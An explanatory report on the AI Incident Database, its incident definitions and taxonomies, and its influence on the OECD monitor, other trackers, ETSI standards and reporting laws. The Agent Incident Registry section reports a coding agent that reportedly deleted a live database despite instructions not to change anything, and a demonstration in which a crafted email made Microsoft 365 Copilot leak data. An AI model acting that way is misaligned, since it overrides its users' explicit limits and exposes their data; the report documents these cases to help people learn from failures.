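# Sean McGregor's AI Incident Database and its influence on later incident trackers and policy frameworks

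## What the AI Incident Database records and how others can build on it

The AI Incident Database (AIID) is a free public website that catalogues incidents in which artificial intelligence harmed, or nearly harmed, people, property or the environment. Its entries include a pedestrian's death under a self-driving car and court filings with invented citations. Sean McGregor, a machine learning researcher, founded the database, and in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026) he dates the start of the work to late 2018. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit funded by technology companies and governed jointly by companies and civil society groups, opened it to the public in November 2020. A separate non-profit, the Responsible AI Collaborative, now runs it.

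Soon after its launch, the AI Incident Database held 77 incidents drawn from 1,174 articles, according to *Cataloging AI Gone Wrong*, a DeepLearning.AI news item. By mid-November 2026, the highest incident number on its front page was 1828. The database holds somewhat fewer incidents than that, because editors retire a number when they find that two records describe the same event.

Governments, standards bodies and universities have since produced their own incident collections and reporting rules. Identifying what they took from the AIID requires knowing what it contains and which parts McGregor borrowed from elsewhere.

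### The problem and the earlier lists

In 2020, most of what was known about AI failures was in newspaper archives and lists kept by a few individuals. In *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*, published in the 2021 conference proceedings of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), McGregor (2020) argued that companies were repeating the same mistakes as a result. In one of his examples, a social network is about to launch automatic translation. A risk officer who searches the database for "translate" finds a case in which police arrested a user after software translated "good morning" as "attack them". McGregor wrote that nobody could rule out such errors at the time, but the company could at least label the text as machine translation. He also thought the database could help engineers persuade colleagues to act, because they could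 send them a link to a past failure.

Much of the first batch of incidents came from other people's lists. In the launch announcement, Partnership on AI's *When AI Systems Fail*, McGregor thanked Catherine Olsson, formerly of Google Brain; Patrick Hall of the law firm BNH.ai; Charlie Pownall, whose list is now the separate AIAAIC repository; Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville; and several others. The AIID also credits each incident to the first person to submit a report on it, so the 2020 paper cites incident 1, about unsuitable videos on YouTube Kids, under Yampolskiy's name and incident 3 under Olsson's.

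McGregor thought the lists lacked full-text search, broad coverage, stable numbering and a way for others to add to them. He found those features in two older systems.

### Aviation records and the CVE list

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) keeps a searchable database of air accidents and incidents, with the findings of expert investigators. In aviation, a cockpit fire that the crew puts out quickly is an incident, and it becomes an accident if it burns them. The AIID uses "incident" for both. McGregor reports that deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970, and he partly credits this habit of self-examination. It is hard to tell from that figure how much the habit contributed, since safety systems and training improved over the same decades.

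The other model comes from computer security. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list, which the MITRE Corporation maintains, gives every publicly known software flaw a number. It had 141,076 entries when McGregor wrote. The numbers are useful because everyone else can refer to them, so two analysts can be certain they mean the same flaw even if they disagree about how bad it is. A separate scheme, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, attaches severity ratings to CVE numbers, and researchers and software firms attach other information.

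McGregor wanted the AIID to catalog AI failures as CVE catalogs software flaws, with searchable narratives like those in aviation databases. Unlike the NTSB's aviation records, which are based on official investigations, AIID records are based mostly on press coverage, and the database's editors do not rule on whether an allegation is true.

### From a news story to a numbered incident

Someone first submits a link to a public document through a form on the site. This document, usually a news article but sometimes a court filing or a regulator's notice, is an incident report. An editor then decides whether it concerns an event already in the database. If so, the report joins the existing incident. If not, the editor creates a new incident with its own number, which researchers can cite. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) set out the current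 rules in October. Under these rules, the editor also writes a title and a neutral description of about 500 characters, picks a date, and names the alleged developer, the organisation or person that used the system, the harmed parties and the system itself. Outside groups can then add their own labels to the incident.

For example, the AIID groups two plane crashes under Incident 3. Lion Air flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX 8, crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Ejere the following March. The NTSB's *Investigation of Lion Air Flight 610 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302* covers both crashes, which killed 346 people. Suspicion fell on MCAS, an automatic flight control system. In 2020, Incident 3 linked 18 reports, and McGregor saw their variety as useful because people disagreed about how much to blame the technology and how much to blame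 human factors.

McGregor took the number of reports as a rough gauge of public interest and predicted that incident 3 would gather thousands once the site opened, but the AI Incident Database's *Report 374* page later showed 20. Evidently the count depends on what volunteers submit. He also deliberately left incidents untitled because he thought companies and campaigners would never agree on wording, but incident 3 and the others now have titles.

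Putting both crashes under one number was a choice. The automated news monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has at least two entries on the same disaster, *Boeing 737 Max AI System Malfunction Leads to Fatal Crashes* (2020) and *Boeing 737 Max MCAS AI System Linked to Fatal Crashes* (2020). Some readers would object that MCAS followed fixed rules and was hardly AI. The AIID's founders avoided that argument by choosing what the AI Incident Database calls an "adaptive criteria" instead of a strict definition of AI. This is a set of editing rules that grows as new cases come in.

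They did define "incident". The short version, which McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022), in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, discuss, is "an alleged harm or near harm event where an AI system is implicated". Each part does some work:

- "Alleged" lets editors include a case before any court or regulator has settled it.
- "Near harm" covers cases where something outside the system prevented the damage. If a worker cuts the power to a robot that is behaving dangerously, that counts; if the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down, it usually does not.
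- "Implicated" calls for a rough causal test. Editors ask whether the same harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system.
- "Event" excludes dangers that have not yet led to anything. By 2022 a backlog of those had built up in the review queue, and the editors gave them a category of their own, "issues".

Others define AI incidents differently. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) notes that no consensus definition had emerged by July of that year.

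### Why there is no official classification

Incident records are much more useful when sorted using a taxonomy, a fixed set of categories such as types of harm or technical causes. The AIID did not issue an official taxonomy, and McGregor attributes this largely to the politics of the Partnership on AI, where companies and their critics sat on the same board. In 2018, Google released a set of images and a competition meant to reduce bias in image recognition, and a working group at the Partnership briefly considered endorsing them. The members could not agree, because some doubted that anyone should be improving computer vision for use on people at all.

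A group that could not settle that question was unlikely to agree on what had gone wrong in hundreds of disputed cases, so the database lets each outside group keep its own taxonomy under its own name. In McGregor's mock-up, a fairness charity and a business consultancy tag the same incidents, and a user can filter by either set of tags or both. He expected the taxonomies to compete for attention. In *Representation and Imagination for Preventing AI Harms* (2021), he also gave a more principled reason, that reasonable people can have good grounds for classifying the same incident differently.

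Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) built the taxonomy that policy researchers know best. It separates tangible harm, such as injury or financial loss, from intangible harm, which nobody can observe directly and which often depends on social norms. According to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1* page, two annotators classify each incident independently, colleagues review the result, and a random sample goes through a further check. McGregor reported in 2021 that, under an early version of the taxonomy, only 24 percent of incidents involved physical health and safety, while harms to social and political systems, psychology and civil liberties made up more than half. CSET also designed the underlying framework to be adapted to other data, and its *Adding structure to AI Harm* explains how to do this, using the AI Incident Database version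 as the worked example.

The Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF) taxonomy, by Nikiforos Pittaras and McGregor, covers the causes of incidents. In incident 36, a Chinese system shamed a woman for jaywalking because her picture was on the side of a passing bus. An annotator might enter the identification of jaywalkers as the goal, face recognition as the method, and the system's inability to tell a person from a photograph as the failure. Press reports rarely contain enough engineering detail to confirm all three, so annotators mark each entry as "known" or "potential" and record the passage and reasoning behind it.

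Neither taxonomy covers the whole database. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reports that the AIID had more than 750 incidents, of which 214 had CSET labels and 188 had GMF labels, so statistics from either taxonomy describe a minority of the incidents. The GMF taxonomy also fits some incidents badly. For example, a deepfake that deceives voters causes harm without any technical failure, because the software did what its user wanted. The database now includes a third taxonomy, from the MIT AI Risk Repository. According to the AI Incident Database's *List of taxonomies*, each taxonomy's contributors are responsible for it.

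### Hard cases

Deciding what counts as one incident turned out to be difficult. Paeth and colleagues, who had all worked on the AIID or its taxonomies, describe the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the algorithm entered the process and, because some parents lost their children to foster care, when the harm ended. An editor could record one incident for the whole scandal or one for each family, and the AIID records it as a single incident, number 101.

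Repetition raises a similar problem. A translation program can make the same sexist error for any number of users, and a carmaker's driver-assistance software can fail in the same way on many roads. For these cases the editors introduced the "variant", a separate event that involves the same system and has similar causes and harms. Other harms may be impossible for any one person to demonstrate. Incident 348 concerns a study of YouTube, which reportedly recommended more election-fraud content to users who already doubted the result. The editors accepted it as a harm to society, though they concede that such entries are the hardest to compare with others.

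The 2026 guide sets out rules based on this experience. Editors add a lawsuit or recall that follows an event to the original incident rather than creating a new one. For a long-running harm, they use the date of the first documented harm, and use a filing or publication date only when nothing better exists. They can record a disinformation campaign and a striking episode within it separately, provided they link the two records.

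Better editing cannot remove uncertainty about the facts of an incident. Outsiders seldom know which model a company was running. Paeth and colleagues point out that the company may not know everything either, because customers alter systems and logs go missing, so even compulsory reporting would leave gaps. Causation is even harder to establish because it depends on what would have happened without the AI. In the main record, editors indicate doubt with words such as "reportedly" and "allegedly", and sometimes with a short note. Only the GMF labels record doubt in a form that researchers can filter.

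Incident counts in the AIID also depend a good deal on what one editor reads, so they cannot serve as rates of harm. Of the 148 incidents the editors added between May and July 2026, at least 15 concern Kosovo. In *AI Incident Roundup*, lead editor Daniel Atherton (2026) explains that reports of fake election videos led him to the local press, and that he then worked backwards through older coverage. The leaderboard on the AI Incident Database's *About* page credits him with 902 new incidents; the next named contributor has 93.

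### Who runs it, and how to recognise its influence

The database moved from the Partnership on AI to the Responsible AI Collaborative, which McGregor and others founded to look after it. The new organisation reached full staffing on 12 July 2022 (Schwartz, 2022, *RAIC Holds First All-Hands Meeting*). The Digital Safety Research Institute, part of the non-profit UL Research Institutes, has been a partner since February 2024 and supplies engineers. McGregor is executive director. The board includes Hall, whose list fed the original collection, and Heather Frase, who co-wrote CSET's harm framework.

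Four kinds of evidence can connect a later project to the AIID, and they differ a good deal in strength.

Reuse of records, in which a later project takes AIID incidents or reports as its source data, is the easiest kind of influence to verify. The MIT AI Incident Tracker does this openly.

A project reuses the AIID's design or fields when it adopts the database's categories, definitions or structure. MIT's *Harm Taxonomy* is a clear case, because it states that ten of its thirteen harm categories are based on CSET's. Without such a statement, resemblance is weak evidence of reuse, because the AIID's own design came from aviation and CVE, and a later database with numbered entries may have drawn on the same sources. The AI Vulnerability Database, for example, was also inspired by CVE.

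Frase and McGregor also both belong to the OECD's network of AI experts, which gave them a chance to bring the AIID's experience into its work. Membership alone doesn't show which of their ideas survived the drafting, so it is limited evidence for McGregor's 2026 statement that the OECD built its reporting framework on foundations he and his colleagues "helped lay".

Merely citing the AI Incident Database (AIID) is the weakest way to build on it. For instance, the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* lists the AIID, but with a disclaimer that the OECD has neither vetted nor endorsed the tools in the catalogue.

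## The OECD monitor and other collections of AI incidents

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) has more than ten times as many entries as the AIID. It draws them from a news service, not from the AIID, so the AIID could have influenced only its definitions and design. McGregor and several colleagues took part in the early work on the definitions, and the OECD's papers show roughly how much of their approach the OECD kept.

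### From the 2022 workshops to the 2024 definitions

OECD experts began working on AI risk and incidents in 2020, the year the AIID opened. In March 2022 the OECD discussed a "Global AI Incident Tracker" in Singapore with Google, Microsoft, several banks and others. The AIID was not on the list of participants and first appears in the OECD's records of a later workshop, so the OECD was considering a tracker before then.

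Two informal workshops on a trial definition of "AI incident" followed, on 19 July and 11 August 2022. The OECD paper *Stocktaking for the Development of an AI Incident Definition* (Perset, Aranda and colleagues, 2023) lists the AIID as a participant, alongside the European Commission, CSET and the US standards institute NIST. The list names only organisations, but the acknowledgements thank McGregor, with "AIID and Responsible AI Collaborative" after his name.

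The draft definition from these consultations was close to the AIID's. It covered events in which an AI system "[allegedly]" caused harm to "person(s), property, or the environment", while the AIID's full definition has "people, property, or the environment". The OECD draft separated near misses from incidents, whereas the AIID includes them. But the draft described a near miss as harm avoided "as a matter of circumstance and not due to safety measures", which is nearly the test the AIID's editors apply to near harm.

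The resemblance suggests a link, but there are other possible sources. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act also referred to harm to people, property and the environment. The AIID's editors were working out their own rules on incidents and issues in 2022, so ideas could have travelled in either direction.

In January 2023 the OECD set up an Expert Group on AI Incidents to develop a reporting framework and the monitor. It published the stocktaking paper that October and released a test version of the monitor the same week. In its announcement, the OECD named the Responsible AI Collaborative as one of the "important initiatives" in the expert group. The monitor's search filters, however, followed an earlier OECD framework for classifying AI systems. The OECD's *AI Incidents* overview calls the monitor a "reality check" on whether the definition and framework work in practice.

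The OECD settled its definitions in May 2024. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, define an AI incident as an event, a series of events or a circumstance in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction "directly or indirectly leads to" at least one of four kinds of harm:

- injury or harm to people's health, including their mental health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
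- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- damage to communities, the environment or property

A hazard is an event or circumstance that "could plausibly lead to" an incident. Near misses count as hazards.

The strongest documented link to the AIID is in the acknowledgements, where Perset and Aranda thank Kevin Paeth for "initial research, stocktaking and drafting". Paeth was then at UL Research Institutes, whose Digital Safety Research Institute is the AIID's partner, and was later the first author of the AIID editors' paper. Perset and Aranda also thank McGregor and Heather Frase, among others, for feedback.

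The final definition nevertheless departed from the AIID's wording. It dropped "allegedly" and classed near misses, which the draft had already separated from incidents, as a kind of hazard. Its four kinds of harm closely match those in the AI Act's definition of a "serious incident", in the same order, and Perset and Aranda name the proposed Act as one of their sources. McGregor's statement that he and his colleagues "helped lay" the foundations therefore fits the early research and drafting better than the published definition, which draws more on European law.

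### How the monitor finds incidents

OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* sets out the process in use since November 2024. The monitor previously relied on older machine learning techniques, and by 2025 the OECD was relabelling the earlier entries with the new method. The system runs once a day:

1. Event Registry, a news service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day, groups articles about the same happening into an "event". The monitor retrieves the events that involve AI, about 1,000 a day.
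2. A small language model, GPT-4o mini, reads the summary of each event and discards those that seem irrelevant. A larger model, GPT-4o, sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.
3. The models then classify the individual articles from their full text, and the most common label wins. If the summary pointed to an incident but two of the three articles describe a hazard, the event becomes a hazard.
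4. A third model, o3-mini, writes a title and summary and fills in details such as the country, the type of harm and its severity. It works from three articles, each from a different outlet, and the system favours outlets that rank highly in their own country.
5. The system finds the ten existing entries with the most similar summaries, and o3-mini judges whether any of them belongs with the new event. If none does, the event becomes a new entry.

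The OECD has evidently changed the process since it wrote this description. The explanations with recent entries use two categories, "Complementary Information" and "Beneficial Use", that are not on the methodology page.

That page also has two figures for the monitor's output, around 10 incidents and hazards a day in one place and 30 in another. The higher figure fits the recent growth of the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, which went from about 18,935 entries on 12 November 2026 to about 19,660 by 6 December, or about 30 a day. The AIID's editors added fewer than two a day between May and July.

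### Why the totals are not comparable

The two collections treat near harms differently. In early December 2026 the monitor picked up a romance scam in Miaoli, Taiwan. A scammer had sent an 81-year-old man AI-generated pictures and asked him for money for a funeral, but bank staff and police recognised the fakes and stepped in before he lost anything. The AIID would treat this as an incident, because outsiders prevented the harm. Under the OECD's definitions it is a near miss and therefore a hazard, but the monitor's model labelled it an incident on the grounds that AI had played a direct role in the attempt. Filtering the monitor for incidents will therefore return some entries that the OECD's definition excludes.

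Many of the hazards also do not qualify as events for the AIID, which requires something to have happened. In the same week, the monitor recorded Bill Gates's warning to the US Congress about jobs and cyberattacks, an Anthropic investor's warning about human extinction, and Tesla's plan for worldwide autonomous driving by 2027. The OECD's definition includes these because it covers risks that could lead to incidents.

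The AIID and the OECD monitor also select incidents differently. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026), which McGregor co-wrote, reports that the AIID had received 5,866 submissions, 4,932 of them from 123 named contributors. Most of these people send in stories they happen to come across. The monitor doesn't depend on what people happen to read, and in a single week it can pick up local stories from Hungary, Brazil, South Korea and Vietnam. But it also collects more noise, because its filters let through trend pieces and reports of possible vulnerabilities. Since 2023 the OECD has planned to accept public submissions, as the AIID does, but in 2025 it was still developing the process.

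The hardest problem is deciding what counts as one incident. The monitor collects articles about an event for only four days, and the OECD acknowledges that later coverage is likely to become a separate event. A lawsuit filed a year after an accident can therefore produce a second incident, whereas the AIID's editors would add it to the original one. Duplicates can also appear on the same day, as on 4 December 2026, when the monitor gained two entries about bitcoin's fall below $50,000 amid fears that AI could break its cryptography.

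Other entries each cover many events. One of the monitor's incidents from that day covers AI-assisted fraud across Brazil, with estimated losses of up to 57.8 billion reais a year. The AIID also has broad entries. Mengesha and colleagues searched it for cases in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two matching incidents for 2024, each about one person, and 12 for 2025, which they estimated represented between 10,014 and 110,025 instances of harm. One of the 12 drew on an OpenAI statement about its users in general.

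In 2026 Mengesha and colleagues counted 1,460 incidents in the AIID, against 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in the monitor. Given these differences, the figures are very weak evidence of which collection covers more real harm. Either collection's total can rise because journalists pay more attention or because more people use AI, even if each use is no more likely to cause harm, so growth does not show that AI is becoming more dangerous.

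Researchers who combine the collections have to recount the incidents. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) pooled the AIID, the monitor and the AIAAIC repository. They used language models to screen the monitor's entries again for actual harm and to group records that described the same incident. They adopted the AIID's rule for what counts as one incident, including its treatment of later lawsuits, and credited the AIID for it.

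The researchers ended up with 9,001 incidents since 2016. Of these, 2,872 came from the AIID and AIAAIC, and 6,129 appeared only in the monitor. The monitor had listed 9,218 incidents earlier in the year, so about a third or more of its entries seem to have been duplicates, cases the other two collections already had, or reports without actual harm. Even so, the remaining 6,129 are a large addition to what human editors had found. Some duplicates probably remain among them, because the researchers told the model to keep records separate when it was unclear whether they described the same incident.

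The monitor does have one advantage for studying trends. It starts from all AI-related news events, so the OECD can calculate what share of them are incidents. The AIID has no such baseline, since people send it only the stories they think qualify. In OECD's *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026), a conference talk in January, the monitor's builders reported that the number of incidents was rising but their share of AI events was stable. By November the monitor's front page described that share as falling. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the coverage into 14 themes and compares their shares. These figures measure news coverage, and the OECD now describes the site as an "automated media discourse monitor".

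### AIAAIC and AVID

Charlie Pownall started the AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) repository in 2019, more than a year before the AIID opened. The AIID took some of its first incidents from his list, and this is the best-documented borrowing between the two.

There is less evidence of influence in the other direction. Allmendinger and colleagues merged the collections by first joining records that shared an AIID number, which suggests that some records in the other collections carry one. If so, the editors of those collections use AIID numbers as a common reference, as McGregor had hoped. This reuse would be modest and wouldn't show that AIAAIC had changed its own design.

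The AIAAIC and AIID databases record quite different information. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) compares their fields. AIAAIC records the country, sector, technology and purpose of a system, and what drew the media's attention to it. The AIID's core record lacks these fields but, unlike AIAAIC's, names the harmed parties. In September 2024 AIAAIC held 1,009 incidents and 411 "issues", while the AIID held 759 incidents.

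AIAAIC's scope is also wider. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) notes that AIAAIC includes events that could cause harm but have not. Agarwal and Nene object to its entries on smog from gas turbines at a data centre of the AI company xAI and on waste from a Microsoft data centre, because no AI application caused the damage. Their objection is fair if every entry is supposed to be an AI failure, but AIAAIC also sets out to cover controversies around the technology.

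Their third case is less convincing. They say a lawsuit over the use of copyrighted work to train AI models may not fit the OECD's definition, but Perset and Aranda had given almost exactly this example of harm during development, before a system is in wide use.

The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) catalogues weaknesses in AI systems more than the harm they cause. A vulnerability can exist for years without hurting anyone, so an AVID entry may not match any AIID incident. Agarwal and Nene counted about 40 vulnerabilities in AVID in September 2024, sorted under headings such as security, ethics and performance. The known connection between AVID and the AIID is that both were modelled on the CVE list, so their resemblance is not evidence that one borrowed from the other.

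### The Agent Incident Registry

A newer collection covers AI agents, which are systems that use tools to do things such as run code or send email. In *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) present 487 records of events that became public between 2022 and early September 2026. They argue that general databases rarely record the details a security tester needs, such as what the agent had permission to do and what set off the failure.

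They searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories, court records and the press, and found 602 candidates. Merging 115 duplicates left 487 records. Each record needed a working link to a supporting document and a word-for-word quotation that established the event. They set aside another 52 leads that lacked this support. They also excluded deepfakes, disputes over training data, audits of biased output and most cases in which someone merely tricked a chatbot into producing forbidden text. As a result, the registry leaves out much of what the AIID contains.

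The registry separates harm that happened from harm that someone showed to be possible. In July 2025 a coding agent on the software platform Replit reportedly deleted a company's live database despite repeated instructions not to change anything, which counts as realized harm. A month earlier, researchers showed that a specially written email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data. The registry lists that case as a demonstration because there was no documented harm to any customer.

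In 336 of the records, a generative AI system acted as an agent, and 81 of those, or 24 percent, involved realized harm. Kumar and colleagues warn that this share does not measure the risk of deploying an agent. Nobody knows how many agents were running without trouble, and the figure depends heavily on how cases reach the public, as the full set of 487 records shows:

| How the case became public | Records | With realized harm |
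|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in the wild | 110 | 92 |
| Safety failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Responsible disclosure of a weakness | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

If security researchers published twice as many demonstrations next year, the share with realized harm would fall even if agents became no safer. A single prolific website can also change the share. Excluding the registry's largest source raises it from 24 percent to 31 percent, and excluding the ten largest raises it to 40 percent.

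The same problem affects comparisons of harm between simple assistants and fully autonomous systems. Among the 336 records, realized harm occurred in 8 percent of those involving assistants and 54 percent of those involving autonomous systems. But most of the assistant cases were disclosures or demonstrations, while many more of the autonomous ones were attacks or accidents. When Kumar and colleagues adjusted the full catalogue for this difference, the shares were 42 and 45 percent. They don't treat the adjusted figures as reliable either, because some of the groups were tiny.

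The labels also warrant caution. One person made or settled all the initial labels, and the second reviewer could see them while checking, so there is no independent measure of agreement. The researchers also disclose that their employer sells security products for agents.

Kumar and colleagues acknowledge some of the AIID's influence on their registry. They credit the AIID with having "established the case for learning from deployed AI failures", and their subtitle, *Toward Preventing Repeated AI Agent Failures*, echoes the title of McGregor's 2020 paper. They also relied on the AIID's English summaries for some events in other countries, though they don't say how many records they reused. They credit the registry's permanent numbering to CVE and a related list of software weaknesses, the same tradition McGregor had drawn on. More than half of the registry's records are disclosures or demonstrations,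 so its contents are closer to AVID's than to the AIID's.

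## The OECD reporting framework, technical standards and reporting laws

In February 2025 the OECD published a list of 29 criteria for describing an AI incident. It wanted governments to collect the same information so that officials could compare incidents across borders, but it left each country free to decide how to respond. McGregor says he and his colleagues "helped lay" the foundations for this list. In *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) explain how they drew up the list, with enough detail to test most of his claim.

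### From 88 criteria to 29

They started from four existing sources and counted the criteria in each:

- the OECD's 2022 framework for classifying AI systems, with 37
- the AIID, with 70 in the CSET taxonomy and 18 in the GMF taxonomy
- the OECD's portal on product recalls, where governments publicise faulty goods, with 16
- the OECD's own incident monitor, with 27

These add up to 168. Perset and colleagues reduced them to a pool of 88, presumably by merging overlapping criteria, though they don't describe this step. The pool came from all four sources, and it is a coincidence that the AIID's 70 and 18 also add up to 88.

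Perset and colleagues then chose 29 criteria from the pool. They kept all ten that appeared in at least three of the four sources and added 19 "complementary" criteria that they considered essential, such as who is submitting the report and how large the harm was.

Only seven of the 29 criteria are mandatory. Some common criteria are optional, including the country, the industry and the groups affected, each of which appeared in at least three sources.

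### Filling in the seven mandatory fields

In Incident 171 in the AIID, a traffic camera in Bath mistook a woman's top for a number plate. She was walking along a bus lane in a top that said "KNITTER", and her bag strap covered part of the word, which the camera read as KN19 TER, according to The Drive's *Driver Fined After Traffic Camera Thinks Pedestrian's Shirt Is a License Plate* (2021). The plate belonged to David Knight, who lived 120 miles away in Surrey. Bath council sent him a £90 fine and later agreed to cancel it, according to PetaPixel's *Traffic Camera Mistakes Woman for Car, Issues Ticket to Car Owner* (2021).

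Someone reporting this to the OECD's specification might write:

| Mandatory field | Possible answer |
|---|---|
| Title | Traffic camera reads pedestrian's top as a number plate, and council fines an unrelated driver |
| Description | A bus-lane camera in Bath read "KNITTER", partly hidden by a bag strap, as KN19 TER. The council fined the owner of that plate £90 and later agreed to cancel the fine. |
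| How the AI system relates to the incident | Direct cause; human error |
| Submitter | An AIID editor, with an email address, from a public interest body |
| Supporting material | Link to The Drive's article |
| Severity | Incident |
| Harm type | Economic or property |

Two of these answers are debatable. "Human error" belongs there only if someone at the council should have checked the photograph, which showed a woman and no car. The severity field offers "hazard", "serious hazard", "incident", "serious incident" and "disaster". "Incident" seems a better answer than "hazard" because Knight had already received a demand for money and had to get it withdrawn, though one could argue that he lost nothing, since the council agreed to cancel the fine.

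None of the 29 criteria is specifically for recording that sort of doubt, so the reporter would have to explain it in an open-text field such as "Additional information". The GMF labels on the AI Incident Database's *Incident 171* mark uncertainty directly, listing licence plate recognition as the system's known goal but its technical failures only as "potential". The OECD did not adopt this feature.

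The seven required fields also leave out when and where the incident happened and who made the system. Keeping those details optional is practical because outsiders often cannot supply them. The AIID itself lists the camera's developer as unknown. A completed field can still be wrong. The AIID's description of incident 171 says the council fined a Bath resident over the text on her own shirt, which confuses the pedestrian with the driver.

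### How much of the framework came from the AIID

The evidence supports McGregor's wording. The AIID was the only one of the four sources from outside the OECD. Perset and colleagues cited the papers behind both of its taxonomies and thanked McGregor, Kevin Paeth and Heather Frase among more than 40 contributors. They also wrote that the OECD and the AIID "collaborate on AI incident monitoring and reporting", and that the OECD could draw lessons for its monitor from how the AIID vets submissions.

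Calling the framework a version of the AIID would be wrong. Perset and colleagues sorted the criteria under eight headings, five of which come from the OECD's classification framework. The selection rule also favoured the OECD's own material, because three of the four sources belonged to the OECD. A criterion could appear in three sources without being in the AIID, but one found only in the AIID could be included only if Perset and colleagues chose to add it. They don't say which sources each of the 29 criteria came from, so the AIID's share is unknown.

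### From a list to a data format

To exchange records, two databases need the same field names and permitted answers, as well as an agreed list of topics. In March 2026 the European standards body ETSI published a shared format of this kind for AI incidents, AI Common Incident Expression (AICIE).

The first part, ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Incident Reporting; Part 1* (2026), describes a directory where anyone who runs an incident collection or has written a reporting format can publish a short entry with its type, name, address and contact details. Anyone can host a copy of the directory, so no central office controls it. ETSI modelled the directory on Global CVE, a decentralised system for numbering software vulnerabilities. The document lists the AIID among the collections that users have no common way to find or whose records they have no common way to combine,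 and it cites McGregor's original AIID paper in its case for a common framework.

The second part, ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Incident Reporting; Part 2* (2026), contains the incident record. This "common container" has one data field for each of the OECD's 29 criteria, plus a version number. The OECD's seven mandatory criteria are still mandatory. In the Bath case, for example, the severity field, AICIECCseverity, would have the value "incident".

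ETSI made some errors in copying the OECD's answers. Its severity list has "incident" twice and no "disaster", even though Part 1 defines an AI disaster. Its list of AI tasks omits "content generation", the natural choice for a deepfake. Reporters can type in their own answer, but software cannot easily count answers that are worded differently. The machine-readable version also has missing commas and placeholder addresses, which programmers would have to fix before using it. These look like drafting slips that ETSI could correct in a later version.

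The AIID therefore influenced AICIE mainly through the OECD. ETSI also reproduces a form for reporting AI flaws from a 2025 paper that it lists under McGregor's name. The form is a direct link to McGregor, but it comes from his work on disclosing flaws, which is separate from the database.

McGregor also wrote in June 2026 that the OECD framework "kicked off the ETSI and ISO incident standards processes". This is consistent with ETSI's documents, which credit the OECD with the container's structure. There is less evidence for ISO, the international standards organisation. In an earlier article, McGregor and the security researcher Kathrin Grosse described ISO as "considering building upon" the framework. Neither piece names or dates an ISO draft, so the claim about ISO depends on McGregor's statement alone so far.

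### Whether security incidents need their own fields

In *When it comes to AI incidents*, McGregor and Grosse (2025) mainly argue that the OECD framework lacks information that security teams need when someone has attacked an AI system.

One of their examples is a camera that fails to recognise people with certain facial features as human. This harms the people it overlooks, whether or not anyone intended it. But a burglar might also change his appearance so that a home security camera overlooks him. The owner's security firm then needs to know how hard the trick is, how many people know about it, and which other products contain the same component. The answers affect whether to publicise the problem. A public warning helps everyone else if attackers already know the trick, but if hardly anyone knows it, publishing the details before the manufacturer has a fix could cause more break-ins.

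The 29 criteria include an optional field for the steps to reproduce an incident, but none for how widely attackers know of a weakness. McGregor and Grosse suggest either explicitly excluding security incidents from the framework or adding fields that apply only to them. They don't want those fields on every report, because someone describing a human rights violation or an injury from a robot usually has no attack to document, and questions about one would distract from the harm.

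Reporters cannot always easily tell whether an incident is a safety or a security matter. McGregor and Grosse correctly class the Bath fine as an accident, but anyone could try to cause a similar fine deliberately by printing a neighbour's number plate on a shirt and walking down the same bus lane. They therefore also ask for a clear way to pass a case from the safety process to the security one.

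ETSI reached a similar conclusion. It reports that preparing AICIE revealed a basic split between the needs of "AI safety" and "AI security" users, and it planned a third part of the standard, a "security container". This doesn't show that McGregor and Grosse persuaded ETSI, because they were describing tensions that had come up in recent standards work, and both may be accounts of the same disagreement.

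### What the laws require

The OECD framework and AICIE are voluntary. Laws that require companies to report cover far fewer events than the AIID does, and two bills in the US House of Representatives take opposite approaches to the same problem. The table draws on the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, the House Science Committee's *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* and PYMNTS.

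| Law or bill | What it covers | Who receives reports | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems | National market surveillance authorities | 15 days; 10 after a death; 2 for irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement |
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incidents involving the most advanced models | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to an appropriate authority, if death or serious injury is imminent |
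| US bill H.R. 9333 | AI flaws of many kinds | A programme at NIST | None, because reporting is voluntary |
| US bill H.R. 9477 | Certain dangerous incidents | Department of Commerce | 7 days |

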